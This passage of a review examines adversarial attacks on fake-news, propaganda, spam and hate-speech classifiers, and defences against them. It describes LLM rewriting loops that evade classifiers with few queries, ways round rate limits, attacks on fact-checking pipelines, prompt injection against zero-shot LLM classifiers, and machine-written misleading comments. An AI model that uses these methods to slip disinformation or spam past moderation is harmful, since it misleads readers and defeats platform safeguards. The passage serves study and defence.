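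Averaging over sentences can also hide a change in meaning. Suppose a rewrite reverses the meaning of one sentence in a 30-sentence article and leaves the others unchanged. If BLEURT gives the reversed sentence 0.2 and the others 1, the average is 0.97. That score may be reasonable for partisan news, where the other sentences usually repeat the article's message, but it would be misleading if the changed sentence contained the article's only false claim.

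A rewrite of propaganda can keep the facts and still change the correct label, because the label depends on how the sentence tries to persuade. In one of BODEGA's examples, BERT-Attack changes "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The insult remains, so the sentence is probably still propaganda. If a rewrite replaced "hysteria" with "concerns", a classifier could be right to change its label. Language models tend to soften wording like this. The TREPAT team found that they often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, although TREPAT's filter removed most of these.

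Similarity is therefore a poor substitute for relevance in short texts, where a single word can decide the label. A better test would check something specific to each task, such as whether the claim is still false or the sentence still uses the same propaganda technique. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the parts of the score differently for each kind of text, but finding the right weights would require a study of human judgements. Different weights also could not fix the film example, because BLEURT and the character score both compare wording without checking whether the year is correct.

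### What a rate limit achieves

Attacks designed without a query limit become much weaker when they are allowed only 50 queries. The table compares BERT-Attack's results against BERT with and without this limit.

| Task | Labels changed, no limit | Average queries, no limit | Labels changed, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 69.7% | 80 | 34.6% |
| Fact-checking | 77.0% | 147 | 30.9% |
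| Rumours | 43.9% | 774 | 5.3% |
| Partisan news | 96.5% | 648 | 0% |

Older attacks on hate-speech detectors would have similar trouble. In tests from *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), four edit-based attacks needed an average of between 139 and 598 queries per text.

But the TREPAT results show that attackers can adapt. With the same 50 queries, whole rephrasings changed 30.0% of the news labels and 64.4% of the fact-checking labels. Hiding the classifier's probability would stop TREPAT in its present form, because its search uses the probability to find which changes help. Some other attacks would still work. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) reports success rates of up to 52.87% with 50 queries and only labels as feedback. The rewrites by Bethany and colleagues also worked without a probability, and with an even smaller query limit.

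Attackers can also get around the limit by waiting or by using more accounts. At 50 queries a day, BERT-Attack's average of 648 queries per news article would take one account 13 days, or 13 accounts one day. Waiting is a much bigger problem for someone exploiting breaking news than for someone spreading a health myth that will still be circulating next month.

Queries to a surrogate model do not count towards the limit. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares its texts on other models and reports that the attack remains effective with five queries to the target. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion argue that adversarial texts work only against the classifier used to find them, which would make a surrogate useless. But in their BODEGA paper, they expect such texts to also work on other classifiers built on the same language model, and Malcom's comments also worked on detectors not used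 to train it. A platform that relies on a rate limit should therefore also avoid using a well-known public model with few changes.

A limit on similar posts would be harder to avoid than a limit on all posts. Every search described here submits many versions of one text, while an ordinary user rarely posts the same claim 20 times in slightly different words. A platform could count near-duplicates across all accounts and send the whole group to a moderator. Small edits would be easier to match than whole rephrasings, especially on short posts, where the rephrasings' character similarity to the original fell below 0.5. A matching rule loose enough to catch most rephrasings would also group together people who were independently discussing the same news.

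## Rewriting by several cooperating language models

TREPAT uses a language model to generate new wordings and a beam search to choose among them, and the search needs the classifier's probability. Two later systems use language models for both steps, without training a generator. One model rewrites the text, another decides what to change after a failed attempt, and the target classifier has to return only a label.

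### Explaining, planning, rewriting and checking

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked zero-shot classifiers. These are general-purpose language models that label a text using a description of the task, without training on labelled examples. The main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses one language model for four jobs, each with its own instructions.

The model fills four roles. The explainer receives the text and the target's label and suggests reasons for that label, such as the phrase "free offer" in a spam message. The planner turns those reasons into instructions for changing this text. The writer follows the instructions, and the checker scores the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10.

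The attack succeeds if the target's label changes and the similarity score reaches a threshold, usually 6 for Llama-3-70B and 7 for GPT-4o. If not, the explainer examines the failed rewrite, and the planner uses the new explanation and the similarity score to revise its instructions. The loop repeats for up to eight rounds, so the target receives about nine queries per text. The other calls go to the attacker's own model and do not count towards a platform's limit.

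The explanation is a guess, because the explainer has no access to how the target reached its label. Static Deceptor, a version that uses less compute, drops the explainer and the planner. The writer gets fixed instructions, and its only feedback is whether its last attempt changed the label and was similar enough to the original text.

With GPT-4o in every role, the cheaper version was at most five percentage points behind the full version on four of the five datasets. The explanations clearly helped only on spam text messages, where they raised success from 25.25% to 51.51%. The full version costs about 7 cents per text and the cheaper one 1.5 cents.

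### A weaker model with a higher success rate

Sultana and colleagues used only harmful texts: 100 spam text messages, 300 messages from another spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political claims that fact-checkers had rated "Pants on Fire". The table shows the attack success rates for Dynamic Deceptor.

| Texts | Llama attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks Llama | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o |
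|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.54% | 53.13% | 51.51% |
| Other spam | 61.28% | 47.81% | 47.36% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.88% | 93.10% | 96.81% |
| Toxic comments | 86.00% | 53.00% | 75.00% |
| False political claims | 100.00% | 60.87% | 65.48% |

An older attack, in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without guidance, never exceeded a 1.15% success rate against the same targets. Prompt injection, which adds instructions to ignore the task, worked on 38% to 100% of texts against Llama but on less than 6% against GPT-4o. It is also easy to detect, since a language model asked to look for injected instructions found all of them with no false alarms.

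GPT-4o did about as well against Llama as against itself, except on toxic comments. Its guesses about why a text looks like spam apparently help even when another model is the classifier.

Llama, the weaker model, was surprisingly more successful than GPT-4o at attacking Llama, probably because Llama also checked the rewrites and was lenient. When Sultana and colleagues read the spam rewrites from the cheaper attack, they found that many contained only fragments of the original, yet Llama had given them high similarity scores. Llama gave its own rewrites of hateful tweets an average score of 7.7 out of 10, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.10, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o's. Raising Llama's pass mark from 6 to 7 left its success rate on false claims at 100%.

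### When the rewrite removes the offence

One of the tweets rates a person on a scale of 1 to 10 and uses a sexist insult. The planner's instructions for this tweet are to remove the offensive language, and the rewrite replaces the insult with "this person". GPT-4o no longer labels the tweet offensive, so the attack counts as a success. But the rewrite would not help someone who wanted to post the insult, and a moderator might well agree with the new label.

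One rewrite changes a false claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to the weaker claim that he "supported" it, which would need its own fact-check. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites of hateful and toxic texts seemed less aggressive, and that some rewrites of false news relied on invented scenarios.

Rewritten spam messages often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers. The researchers point out that a spammer could put the details back, but the classifier might then recognise the message as spam again.

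Label changes would also explain why Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on more than 90% of offensive tweets but less than 65% of spam. Replacing one word can remove the offence from a tweet, while a rewritten spam message usually has to keep the sales pitch. No human study measured how many rewrites kept their correct label, so the true rate of classifier errors could be far lower than the table shows.

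The transfer results have the same problem. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful rewrites on other classifiers, including older models trained to detect toxic comments or hate speech. Between 68% and 100% of the rewrites also misled these classifiers. For spam text messages written by GPT-4o, the share was 86%, so about 44% of the messages attacked would have passed both classifiers. As with CAT-Gen's rewrites, the result would be the same if the rewriting had made the texts harmless, since any good classifier should label a harmless text harmless.

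They also tested three defences. A perplexity filter, set to flag at most 1% of ordinary texts, missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites. A language model asked to spot subtle manipulation did worse than chance. On toxic comments, GPT-4o flagged 26% of unaltered texts but only 4% of rewrites.

The third defence was to paraphrase each text before classifying it. This restored the correct label for 22% to 25% of GPT-4o's rewrites of spam, but for only about 2% of its rewrites of hateful tweets and 1% of its rewrites of toxic comments. Sultana and colleagues attribute the low rates to language models' tendency to soften hostile text when they paraphrase it. Another reason may be that the rewrites contained no hostility for a paraphrase to restore.

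### Attacking a system that looks things up

Bethany and colleagues targeted pipelines of several components that work in sequence. A fact-checking pipeline reads a claim, searches for evidence and compares the two. A rewritten claim can change the verdict by making the search miss the right evidence or by causing an error in the comparison. The attacker sees only the final verdict, so when a rewrite fails, the attacker can't tell which step resisted it.

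The attacker knows whether the claim is true, which is realistic for someone spreading a lie. GPT-4o rewrites the claims and revises the instructions, using the history of rewrites, check results and verdicts.

A rewrite has to pass four checks. Two use embeddings to measure similarity and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.61 between whole sentences and a BERTScore of at least 0.77. The other two are a check by GPT-4o that the core assertion is the same and a check by the smaller GPT-4o-mini that the text is grammatical and readable. In the published algorithm, every rewrite uses one of the ten queries even if it fails these checks, so an attacker could save queries by running the checks first.

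The test set contained 500 political claims, most of them false. The table gives each pipeline's accuracy on the original claims, followed by success rates on the claims it had judged correctly. In the "fixed" column, the rewriter had ten attempts with the same instructions.

| Pipeline | Accuracy before attack | Success, fixed instructions | Success, revised instructions | Success after simplification |
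|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 71.20% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Perplexity is a commercial service that searches the web as it answers. ICL and Verifact are versions of two research systems that send Google search results to a language model, Qwen2-VL-72B for ICL and GPT-4o-mini for Verifact. ClaimBuster, an older system, finds evidence by matching words.

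*CAMOUFLAGE*, the May 2025 version of this work, has identical success rates, so the experiments are older than the 2026 paper suggests.

### Which designs held up?

The 97% figure for ClaimBuster depends partly on what counts as a wrong answer. When a claim is reworded, ClaimBuster often replies that it lacks enough information, and Bethany and colleagues count that reply as wrong. This outcome is better than "false" for someone spreading a false claim, but ClaimBuster has not labeled the claim true.

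They link resistance to three features: live search, close integration of the search with the comparison, and high accuracy on ordinary claims. Perplexity has all three and was the hardest to fool. But the experiment tested only four systems, which differ in many ways, so it cannot show which of these features caused the resistance. The results for the two research systems count against accuracy as an explanation, since both use the same search engine and Verifact was more accurate than ICL but easier to fool.

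Revising the instructions raised the success rate by 10 percentage points against ICL and by between 2 and 5.5 points against the others. Most successes therefore needed only a capable rewriter with up to ten attempts, without revised instructions.

Some of those successes might have occurred without a rewrite, because a pipeline that searches the live web and uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same claim. If a verdict changed by chance 2% of the time, ten submissions would produce at least one change 18% of the time, which is close to the whole success rate against Perplexity. Chance changes are probably rarer than that, because the edit-based attacks succeeded against Perplexity at most 1.16% of the time. Submitting each original claim ten times unchanged would show how often chance alone changes the verdict.

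In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) show how much an attacker can gain just by choosing among rewrites. A language model with 7 billion parameters rewrote each claim using 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans and distractions, without feedback. The attacks targeted three models that were trained to judge claims and also received the correct evidence.

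A randomly chosen technique cut the target classifiers' accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points. When the attacker could see a target's probabilities and pick the most damaging of the 15 versions, accuracy on short claims fell to between 12.7% and 16.4%.

An attacker may need fewer than ten queries. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) refined claims against a surrogate, a version of GPT-4o with web search, then gave them to three other fact-checking systems. They used no feedback from those systems, but 18.8% to 31.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 4% to 12% for character edits. Bethany and colleagues did not test whether a rewrite that fools one pipeline also fools another.

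### Fluent for a model, harder for a reader

The successful rewrites of political claims have an average perplexity between 73 and 111 under GPT-2, while the originals average 207. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to remove the human-written originals before the rewrites. Dynamic Deceptor's texts passed such a filter for much the same reason.

However, the rewritten claims are less clear to human readers. They are 28% to 54% longer, and their reading-ease score falls from 64 (roughly the level of a 14-year-old) to about 40 (college level). They also use more words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially".

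This suggested a defence to Bethany and colleagues, who had GPT-4o simplify each successful rewrite before the pipeline received it. The attack's success rate fell by about two thirds for ICL and about half for Verifact and Perplexity. An attacker who knew about the simplifier could add it to the attack loop and search for rewrites that still work after simplification, so the reductions would probably be smaller in that case.

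The simplifier is instructed to remove ambiguous qualifiers, which may explain part of its success. If an attack turns "the law causes unemployment" into "the law might cause unemployment", deleting "might" restores the original claim. But an honest writer who chose "might" deliberately would get a verdict on a stronger claim than the one they made. A platform would need to know how often simplification makes the verdict on an ordinary claim wrong before applying it to every claim.

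Both attacks work with labels alone and about ten queries. The attack on pipelines costs more and takes longer, at 30 to 50 cents and 45 to 90 seconds per claim. It also checks meaning more strictly, using two measures that do not come from the model that wrote the text.

### Can a similar model check the meaning?

GPT-4o wrote the claims and also confirmed that their core assertion was unchanged. A model that fails to distinguish "causes" from "might cause" when it writes will probably fail again when it checks. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and rely on the two embedding-based measures to reduce it.

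Those measures can also miss a reversal of meaning. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence calling a project a complete success with one calling it a complete failure. The pair scored 0.96 on BERTScore and 0.82 on cosine similarity, which would pass both of the thresholds used for political claims, although the exact models differ. GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10. A language model is clearly better at detecting such an obvious reversal, but a successful attack is more likely to contain a subtle one.

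Three annotators judged 200 rewritten claims, and the researchers used those judgments to set the thresholds. According to *CAMOUFLAGE*, the combined checks accepted no claims that the annotators had rejected. But the researchers chose the thresholds to avoid such errors on those same 200 claims, so the checks could easily make some on new claims. According to the later paper, nobody has checked the rewrites that fooled the pipelines.

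A rewrite succeeds when the checker rates its meaning as unchanged and the classifier gives it a different label. If the original label was right, either the checker or the classifier is wrong, but the success rate always counts the mistake as the classifier's. A search for successful rewrites will therefore find the checker's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a checker makes this mistake on false claims rewritten by GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B. Their method breaks a claim into small facts and tests whether each fact, including its dates and quantities, can still be recovered from the rewrite.

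Two experts labelled 400 rewrites, and the published percentages imply that they found 220 invalid. A version of the method that judged each rewrite as a whole accepted 110 of those (50%), while the version that broke the claim into facts accepted 40 (18%).

Suppose that 80 of 100 rewrites keep the original meaning and the classifier mislabels eight of them. The other 20 change the meaning enough to require a new label, which the classifier correctly assigns. A checker that passes all the valid rewrites and half of the invalid ones would report 18 successes, 10 of them false. If it passed only 18% of the invalid ones, it would report about 12 successes, about four of them false.

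A similarity threshold did little to filter out rewrites that lost the original false claim. In one test, GPT-4.1 rewrote claims by leaving out or weakening details, and 41.07% of the rewrites changed the verdict. After Cen and colleagues removed rewrites with a sentence similarity below 0.65, the rate was still 40.27%, but only 2.13% kept the original false claim. This was an extreme case because the instructions encouraged omissions. When GPT-4.1 instead made claims more complex, 57.10% of the rewrites misled a BERT classifier, and 51.66% did so while keeping the false claim.

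Checking meaning during the rounds of revision helps even when the checker is imperfect. Ou and colleagues also ran their attack without this check, but kept the same final test, which included human review of borderline cases. Without the check, the verdict changed for slightly more claims (43.3% instead of 42.1%), but valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. The share of changed verdicts that were valid fell from about 87% to 53%.

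Leite and colleagues used human annotators rather than a model to check whether persuasive rewrites kept the correct label. The annotators judged 690 rewrites against the evidence without seeing the original claims. The researchers dropped eight of their 23 initial techniques because rewrites using them kept the correct label at most 80% of the time.

Selecting the most damaging version of each claim can still favor the remaining errors. If a tenth of the rewrites no longer fit their original label, independently of one another, about four in five claims would have at least one such error among their 15 rewrites. A human check therefore needs to cover the texts the attack selects as well as a sample of everything it writes.

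### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both date from 2024. Newer classifiers should be harder to fool, but attackers can use newer models too. Sultana and colleagues expect the attack to improve as language models do, but this would follow only if better models help the attack more than they help the classifier.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* includes GPT-4.1 among its targets. The attack trains a surrogate model on 50 texts that the target has labelled, uses it to guide word replacements, and then submits each adversarial text to the target once. Its best success rate with this single query was 50.81%, so simple word changes can still affect classifiers built on large language models. However, the paper counts any new label as a success, and a language model can invent labels. A change from "joy" to "happy" would count even though the two mean nearly the same.

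In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 had to recognise mathematical problems that GPT-4o had disguised at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy was 98% on the easy and medium levels and 64% on the hard one, where the problems looked like software bug reports. The smaller GPT-5-Nano scored 93%, 64% and 34% on the three levels, and lightweight classifiers scored close to zero on the hard one. The more capable GPT-5 was much harder to mislead, but GPT-4o is an older model and could not revise its text after seeing the answers.

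## Comments written by large language models, and retraining against them

Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, asked language models for comments that would mislead a fake-news detector. They used the comments without first trying them on any detector, unlike the attacks on fact-checking pipelines, which revised a text until the verdict changed. The researchers then trained a more resistant detector, CogniDir, on comments from the same models.

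### Three kinds of misleading comment

Tong and colleagues drew on cognitive psychology to define three kinds of comment. Fact distortion adds invented details, logical confusion draws a faulty conclusion, and emotional manipulation appeals to fear or distrust. In one example, a health bureau truthfully reports no new cases of respiratory illness that week. One comment claims that a hospital recorded 47 new cases. Another argues that nobody would need masks if the report were true. A third cites a friend at the hospital who says officials are hiding deaths.

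The language model first identifies the article's main points and chooses which way to mislead. It then writes a comment of the chosen kind in the tone of an ordinary user. Tong and colleagues divided the generation among three openly available models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B) so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. They fixed the instructions in advance and did not select them by their effect on detectors.

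Two annotators checked 540 of the comments and accepted 90.6% as relevant, natural and of the intended kind. The comments were also close to real ones in an embedding space. Even emotional comments, the most unusual kind, were on average only 0.35 standard deviations further from the centre of the real comments than real comments were. Bland comments would also score well on this measure, so it is weak evidence that a machine-text detector would miss the generated comments.

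Malcom's comments often gave no reason to believe or doubt a story, whereas these LLM-written comments make claims about whether it is true. A detector that uses comments as evidence is supposed to respond to such claims. The comments don't change the article's correct label, but they might also mislead a person who knew nothing else about the illness.

### How much damage the comments did

The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake items, both with ordinary comments and under attack. Weibo16 and Weibo20 contain Chinese social media posts, and RumourEval-19 contains rumours in English. Qwen and Llama classified the items without training on the task, while the other detectors were trained on labelled examples.

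| Detector | Weibo16, ordinary | Weibo16, attacked | Weibo20, ordinary | Weibo20, attacked | RumourEval-19, ordinary | RumourEval-19, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.823 | 0.367 | 0.553 | 0.343 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.598 | 0.324 | 0.582 | 0.363 | 0.377 | 0.219 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.628 | 0.377 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.892 | 0.640 | 0.662 | 0.456 |
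| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.884 | 0.557 | 0.648 | 0.407 |
| CogniDir before retraining | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.822 | 0.552 |

All the detectors did much worse under attack. dEFEND held up fairly well on Weibo16 but not on Weibo20, so its resistance depends on the data as well as its design.

Qwen's score of 0.282 on Weibo16 is far below the roughly 0.49 expected from random guessing. Labelling every item fake would score 0.278, so the comments may have led Qwen to label almost everything fake. Qwen-32B wrote some of the comments, but this cannot fully explain its low score, because Llama wrote none of them and its score also fell sharply.

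The size of Qwen's drop depends on the temperature setting. The main tests used a temperature of 0.2, which leaves a little randomness in the model's answers. When Qwen always chose the most probable word, its score on Weibo16 fell only from 0.805 to 0.495, about the level of guessing. Tong and colleagues call the conclusions stable because the two settings differ by just 0.004 on average on this dataset, but increases and decreases cancel out in that average. Without the randomness, Qwen's score under attack was 0.213 higher and its listed score after retraining was 0.187 lower. It is also unclear what "after retraining" means for a model that Tong and colleagues describe as untrained.

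Tong and colleagues report that the comments changed 36.4% of GenFEND's correct "real" labels and 47.9% of its correct "fake" labels on Weibo16. The rates on the other two datasets ranged from 31.6% to 54.5%. In its black-box tests, Malcom changed at least 77% of the labels it needed to change, using one comment per article. Tong and colleagues' test items have six comments each. The datasets and most of the detectors differ, but the gap suggests that a classifier's feedback gives an attacker a large advantage.

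Even without that feedback, the comments helped the attacker by arguing for the wrong answer as well as by being fluent and relevant. Some of the damage may also come from filling the discussion with machine-written text of any kind. Adding six harmless comments from the same models would separate these effects, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

### Success with no added comments

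Before retraining their own detector, Tong and colleagues also attacked it with up to three malicious comments per item. The reported success rate rose from 14.5% with no added comments to 28.7% with three. It averaged 20.6% for distorted facts, 24.1% for confused logic and 28.3% for emotional appeals.

The 14.5% success rate with no added comment conflicts with the paper's definition of success, which is the usual one of making a correct label wrong. Without a comment, the input is unchanged, so the rate must be zero.

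The reported figures may include every wrong answer, even those the detector would have given without the comments. In that case, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 71.3%, and three comments changed at least 17% of the correct labels, well below the reported 28.7%. The difference between the kinds of comment would also be larger than it looks, with distorted facts adding about six percentage points to the ordinary error rate and emotional appeals about 14.

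Alternatively, the test with no malicious comments may have left out the ordinary ones too. The detector would then have had less evidence than in the original test, which could have changed some labels.

### Turning weaknesses into a training mix

CogniDir's defence is a form of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacks with their correct labels. It is distinctive because the mix of attacks changes during training. The detector encodes an article and its comments with BERT, combines the results and predicts a label. In the first round, it trains on equal numbers of the three kinds of comment.

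After each round, Tong and colleagues test the detector on three validation sets, each with only one kind of malicious comment. For kind $j$, they record the accuracy $a_j$ and the average loss $\ell_j$, and combine them into a vulnerability score $s_j$:

$$q_j = e^{-\ell_j}, \qquad s_j = -a_j \log q_j - (1 - a_j)\log(1 - q_j)$$

Here $q_j$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector assigns to the correct labels. If the detector is right 80% of the time and its average loss is 0.5, then $q_j$ is 0.61 and the score is 0.59. Including the loss makes the score depend on the detector's confidence as well as its accuracy.

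The scores then determine each kind's share of the comments in the next round:

$$p_j = \frac{s_j + 1}{\sum_k (s_k + 1)}$$

Each type's share of the new mix is its score plus 1, divided by the total of those sums. These shares are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 0.2 for distorted facts, 0.4 for confused logic and 0.9 for emotional appeals. Adding 1 to each gives 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9, which total 4.5, so the shares are 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42. The detector then trains for another round on the new mix, and the cycle repeats.

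Adding 1 ensures that every kind stays in training, but it also makes their shares more similar than their scores. In the example, the score for emotional appeals is 4.5 times the score for distorted facts, but its share is only 1.6 times as large.

Rounding can remove the remaining differences between the shares. Each article gets six comments, so the shares correspond to 1.6, 1.87 and 2.53 comments. Tong and colleagues round each number down and give the remaining places to the kinds with the largest fractional parts. This results in two comments of each kind, the same mix that training started with. If the score for emotional appeals were 1.0 instead of 0.9, the split would be one, two and three.

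The score is also 0.33 both when accuracy and $q_j$ are 0.9 and when they are 0.1. A kind of comment that fooled the detector nine times out of ten could therefore get the same share as one that fooled it once in ten. This probably did little harm here, because the reported validation accuracies were all above one half. During training, accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.82 on emotional appeals, from 0.69 to 0.83 on confused logic and from 0.82 to 0.90 on distorted facts.

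### Results after retraining

The table compares the full method with weaker versions by macro-F1 under attack. One version replaces the vulnerability scores with random numbers. Another keeps the scores but converts them to proportions with a softmax.

| Version of CogniDir | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.552 |
| Random scores | 0.821 | 0.792 | 0.613 |
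| Softmax shares | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| Full method | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.812 |

Tong and colleagues also retrained the rival detectors. The highest scores among these rivals on the three datasets were 0.867 (GenFEND), 0.803 (ARG) and 0.709 (L-Defense). Retraining raised dEFEND's score on Weibo16 by only 0.018.

The benefit of adjusting the mix is surprisingly large. With the scores from the earlier example, a softmax would give one, two and three comments of the three kinds, while CogniDir's rule gives two of each. It is hard to explain why changes of this size would lower F1 by 9 to 13 points. The published comparison omits an obvious test, which is to keep equal numbers of each kind in every round. If equal numbers worked as well as the full method, a platform could skip the scoring.

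The test sets are small, with 182 items for Weibo16, 296 for Weibo20 and 55 for RumourEval-19. The full method's accuracy on RumourEval-19 is about 84%, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Tong and colleagues ran the experiment three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.015 in the retrained detector's scores, but repeated runs measure the randomness in training, not how the detector would do on other articles. The published results also contain a mistake in the line for RumourEval-19, which lists F1 scores of 0.883 for real items and 0.888 for fake ones but an average of 0.822.

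### What did the detector learn?

The same three language models wrote the comments for both training and testing, so the detector could have learned to recognise their writing patterns. Tong and colleagues found signs of this when they used only Qwen to write both sets. On RumourEval-19, the retrained detector scored 0.924 under attack, higher than the original detector's 0.822 with ordinary comments, although malicious comments should not make the task easier. Tong and colleagues suspect that the detector learned a shortcut specific to the generator, and they mixed three models in the main experiments to make such a shortcut less useful.

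Mixing generators does not remove a simpler shortcut. If the malicious comments under real stories always cast doubt on them, and those under fake stories always support them, the detector can learn to predict the opposite of what the comments claim. It would do very well on this test, but if a reader honestly pointed out that a story was false, it would count the comment as evidence that the story was true.

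The retrained detector's scores on ordinary comments would reveal this problem, but the published comparison gives only the original detector's. Testing the retrained detector on articles without comments would also help. If it did better with malicious comments than with none, it would be using them as clues to the correct label.

Detectors learn such shortcuts easily. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite real and false items in a positive or negative tone. They paired tone with label in the training data and reversed the pairing in the test. The average accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, fell from 80.2% to 19.2%, far worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to classify the tone. Two language models without task training lost at most about six percentage points, although they started at only 53.9% and 58.8%.

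Testing CogniDir on comments from unfamiliar models would be enough to show how far its protection extends, without training on them. *RADAR* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written fake news, includes a test with an attacker that was not used in training.

Leaving an attack out of training also keeps a detector from learning that attack's quirks. *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that classify a rumour using the whole tree of replies beneath it. The attacker has GPT-3.5 write replies that stay on the broad topic but differ in meaning from the original post, and attaches up to 50 of them to the most influential messages. Zhang and colleagues train the detector on ordinary threads, hiding the most influential tenth of the messages in one copy of each thread and the least influential tenth in another. The detector learns to represent both copies much like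 the full thread, so a small group of messages cannot easily decide the label.

Retraining against such comments raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, with gains ranging from 1.4 to 36.1 points. Accuracy on ordinary threads fell by about 1.4 points. Retraining could also cause errors when one well-informed reply is the best evidence in a thread.

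### Changing the tone of an article

An attacker who controls the article can change its tone directly. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth had a language model rewrite news articles to sound positive, negative or neutral without changing any facts. As with the comments, the attack used no feedback from the detectors. The original label can be trusted only if the rewrite preserves the facts.

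One attack made real articles negative and fake ones positive, because earlier studies had found that fake news tends to be more negative. On PolitiFact, a set of political articles, the F1 score of a detector built on RoBERTa fell from 81.33 to 59.82 (on a scale of 0 to 100). On GossipCop it fell from 74.05 to 57.96. SheepDog, a detector trained on articles in several styles to make it rely on content, lost 11.48 points on PolitiFact and 6.44 on GossipCop.

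Changed facts may explain some of that damage. A misinformation expert compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone, and found altered facts in three of the negative ones, mostly in quotations. A real article with an altered quotation is no longer entirely accurate, so labeling it "fake" is less clearly a mistake. All ten neutral rewrites kept their facts, but with so small a sample, the true rate of changed facts could be as high as about 26%.

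Rewriting fake news in a neutral tone changed the most labels when Llama-3.1-8B was the detector. Neutral rewrites changed 10 of its 22 correct "fake" labels on PolitiFact and 128 of 267 on GossipCop. Positive rewrites changed 4 and 26, and negative ones 2 and 34. Tahmasebi and colleagues explain that news agencies usually aim for a neutral tone, so detectors associate it with real news.

That explanation does not fit every detector. SheepDog labelled almost all the neutral versions of the GossipCop articles as fake, so it was right about 96.46% of the fake articles but only 7.26% of the real ones. A neutral rewrite would therefore help someone get a false story past Llama, but with SheepDog it would mainly harm honest publishers.

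The defence, AdSent, removes the tone before classification. A language model rewrites every training article neutrally, and a version of Llama learns to label the results. The language model also rewrites new articles before the detector labels them. On neutral versions of the test articles, AdSent had an F1 score of 87.76 on PolitiFact, compared with 82.98 for SheepDog. On GossipCop, the scores were 78.33 and 39.63. On the original PolitiFact articles, the two detectors were practically equal, at 89.90 and 89.92, so the defence seems to sacrifice little performance on ordinary news.

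AdSent also did better on an attack it wasn't trained on, in which a language model rewrote real articles in the style of a tabloid and fake ones in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*. Its F1 scores ranged from 84.38 to 87.74, while SheepDog, which was trained for this kind of attack, scored between 79.89 and 82.36. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so a five-point lead amounts to four or five articles. AdSent's larger model may also account for part of the lead. Comparing AdSent with a Llama model trained on unaltered articles would show how much the neutral rewriting contributes, but the only Llama baseline had no task training.

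Later results suggest that the effect of tone varies widely. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. On PolitiFact, SheepDog's accuracy fell from 88.77% to 71.67% for "happiness" but only to 76.11% for "joy", although the two instructions mean nearly the same. On GossipCop, none of the four emotions lowered its accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points.

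Their defence gives the detector both the article and an explanation of its background, and this raised accuracy on the "happiness" rewrites to 75.56%. But GPT-4o writes the explanation from the original article. A platform under attack would usually have only the rewritten version, and an explanation based on that could repeat its slant. AdSent avoids this problem because it needs only the text the platform receives.

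### Attacks that filters let through

The invented report of 47 new cases is correctly spelled and is about the same illness as the article, so the spelling and topic filter from Malcom's tests would be unlikely to remove it. A stricter topic rule would not help, because a truthful correction would use much the same words. A neutral rewrite of a false article is even harder to filter, because its spelling, subject and tone are ordinary.

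Retraining can help here because the detector can learn that a frightening anecdote is poor evidence or that a calm tone does not make a story true. In principle, this also protects against misleading comments written by people, which a machine-text filter would correctly accept as human. Tong and colleagues compared a few generated comments with real misleading posts and found similar patterns, but they did not measure how well CogniDir handles the real ones.

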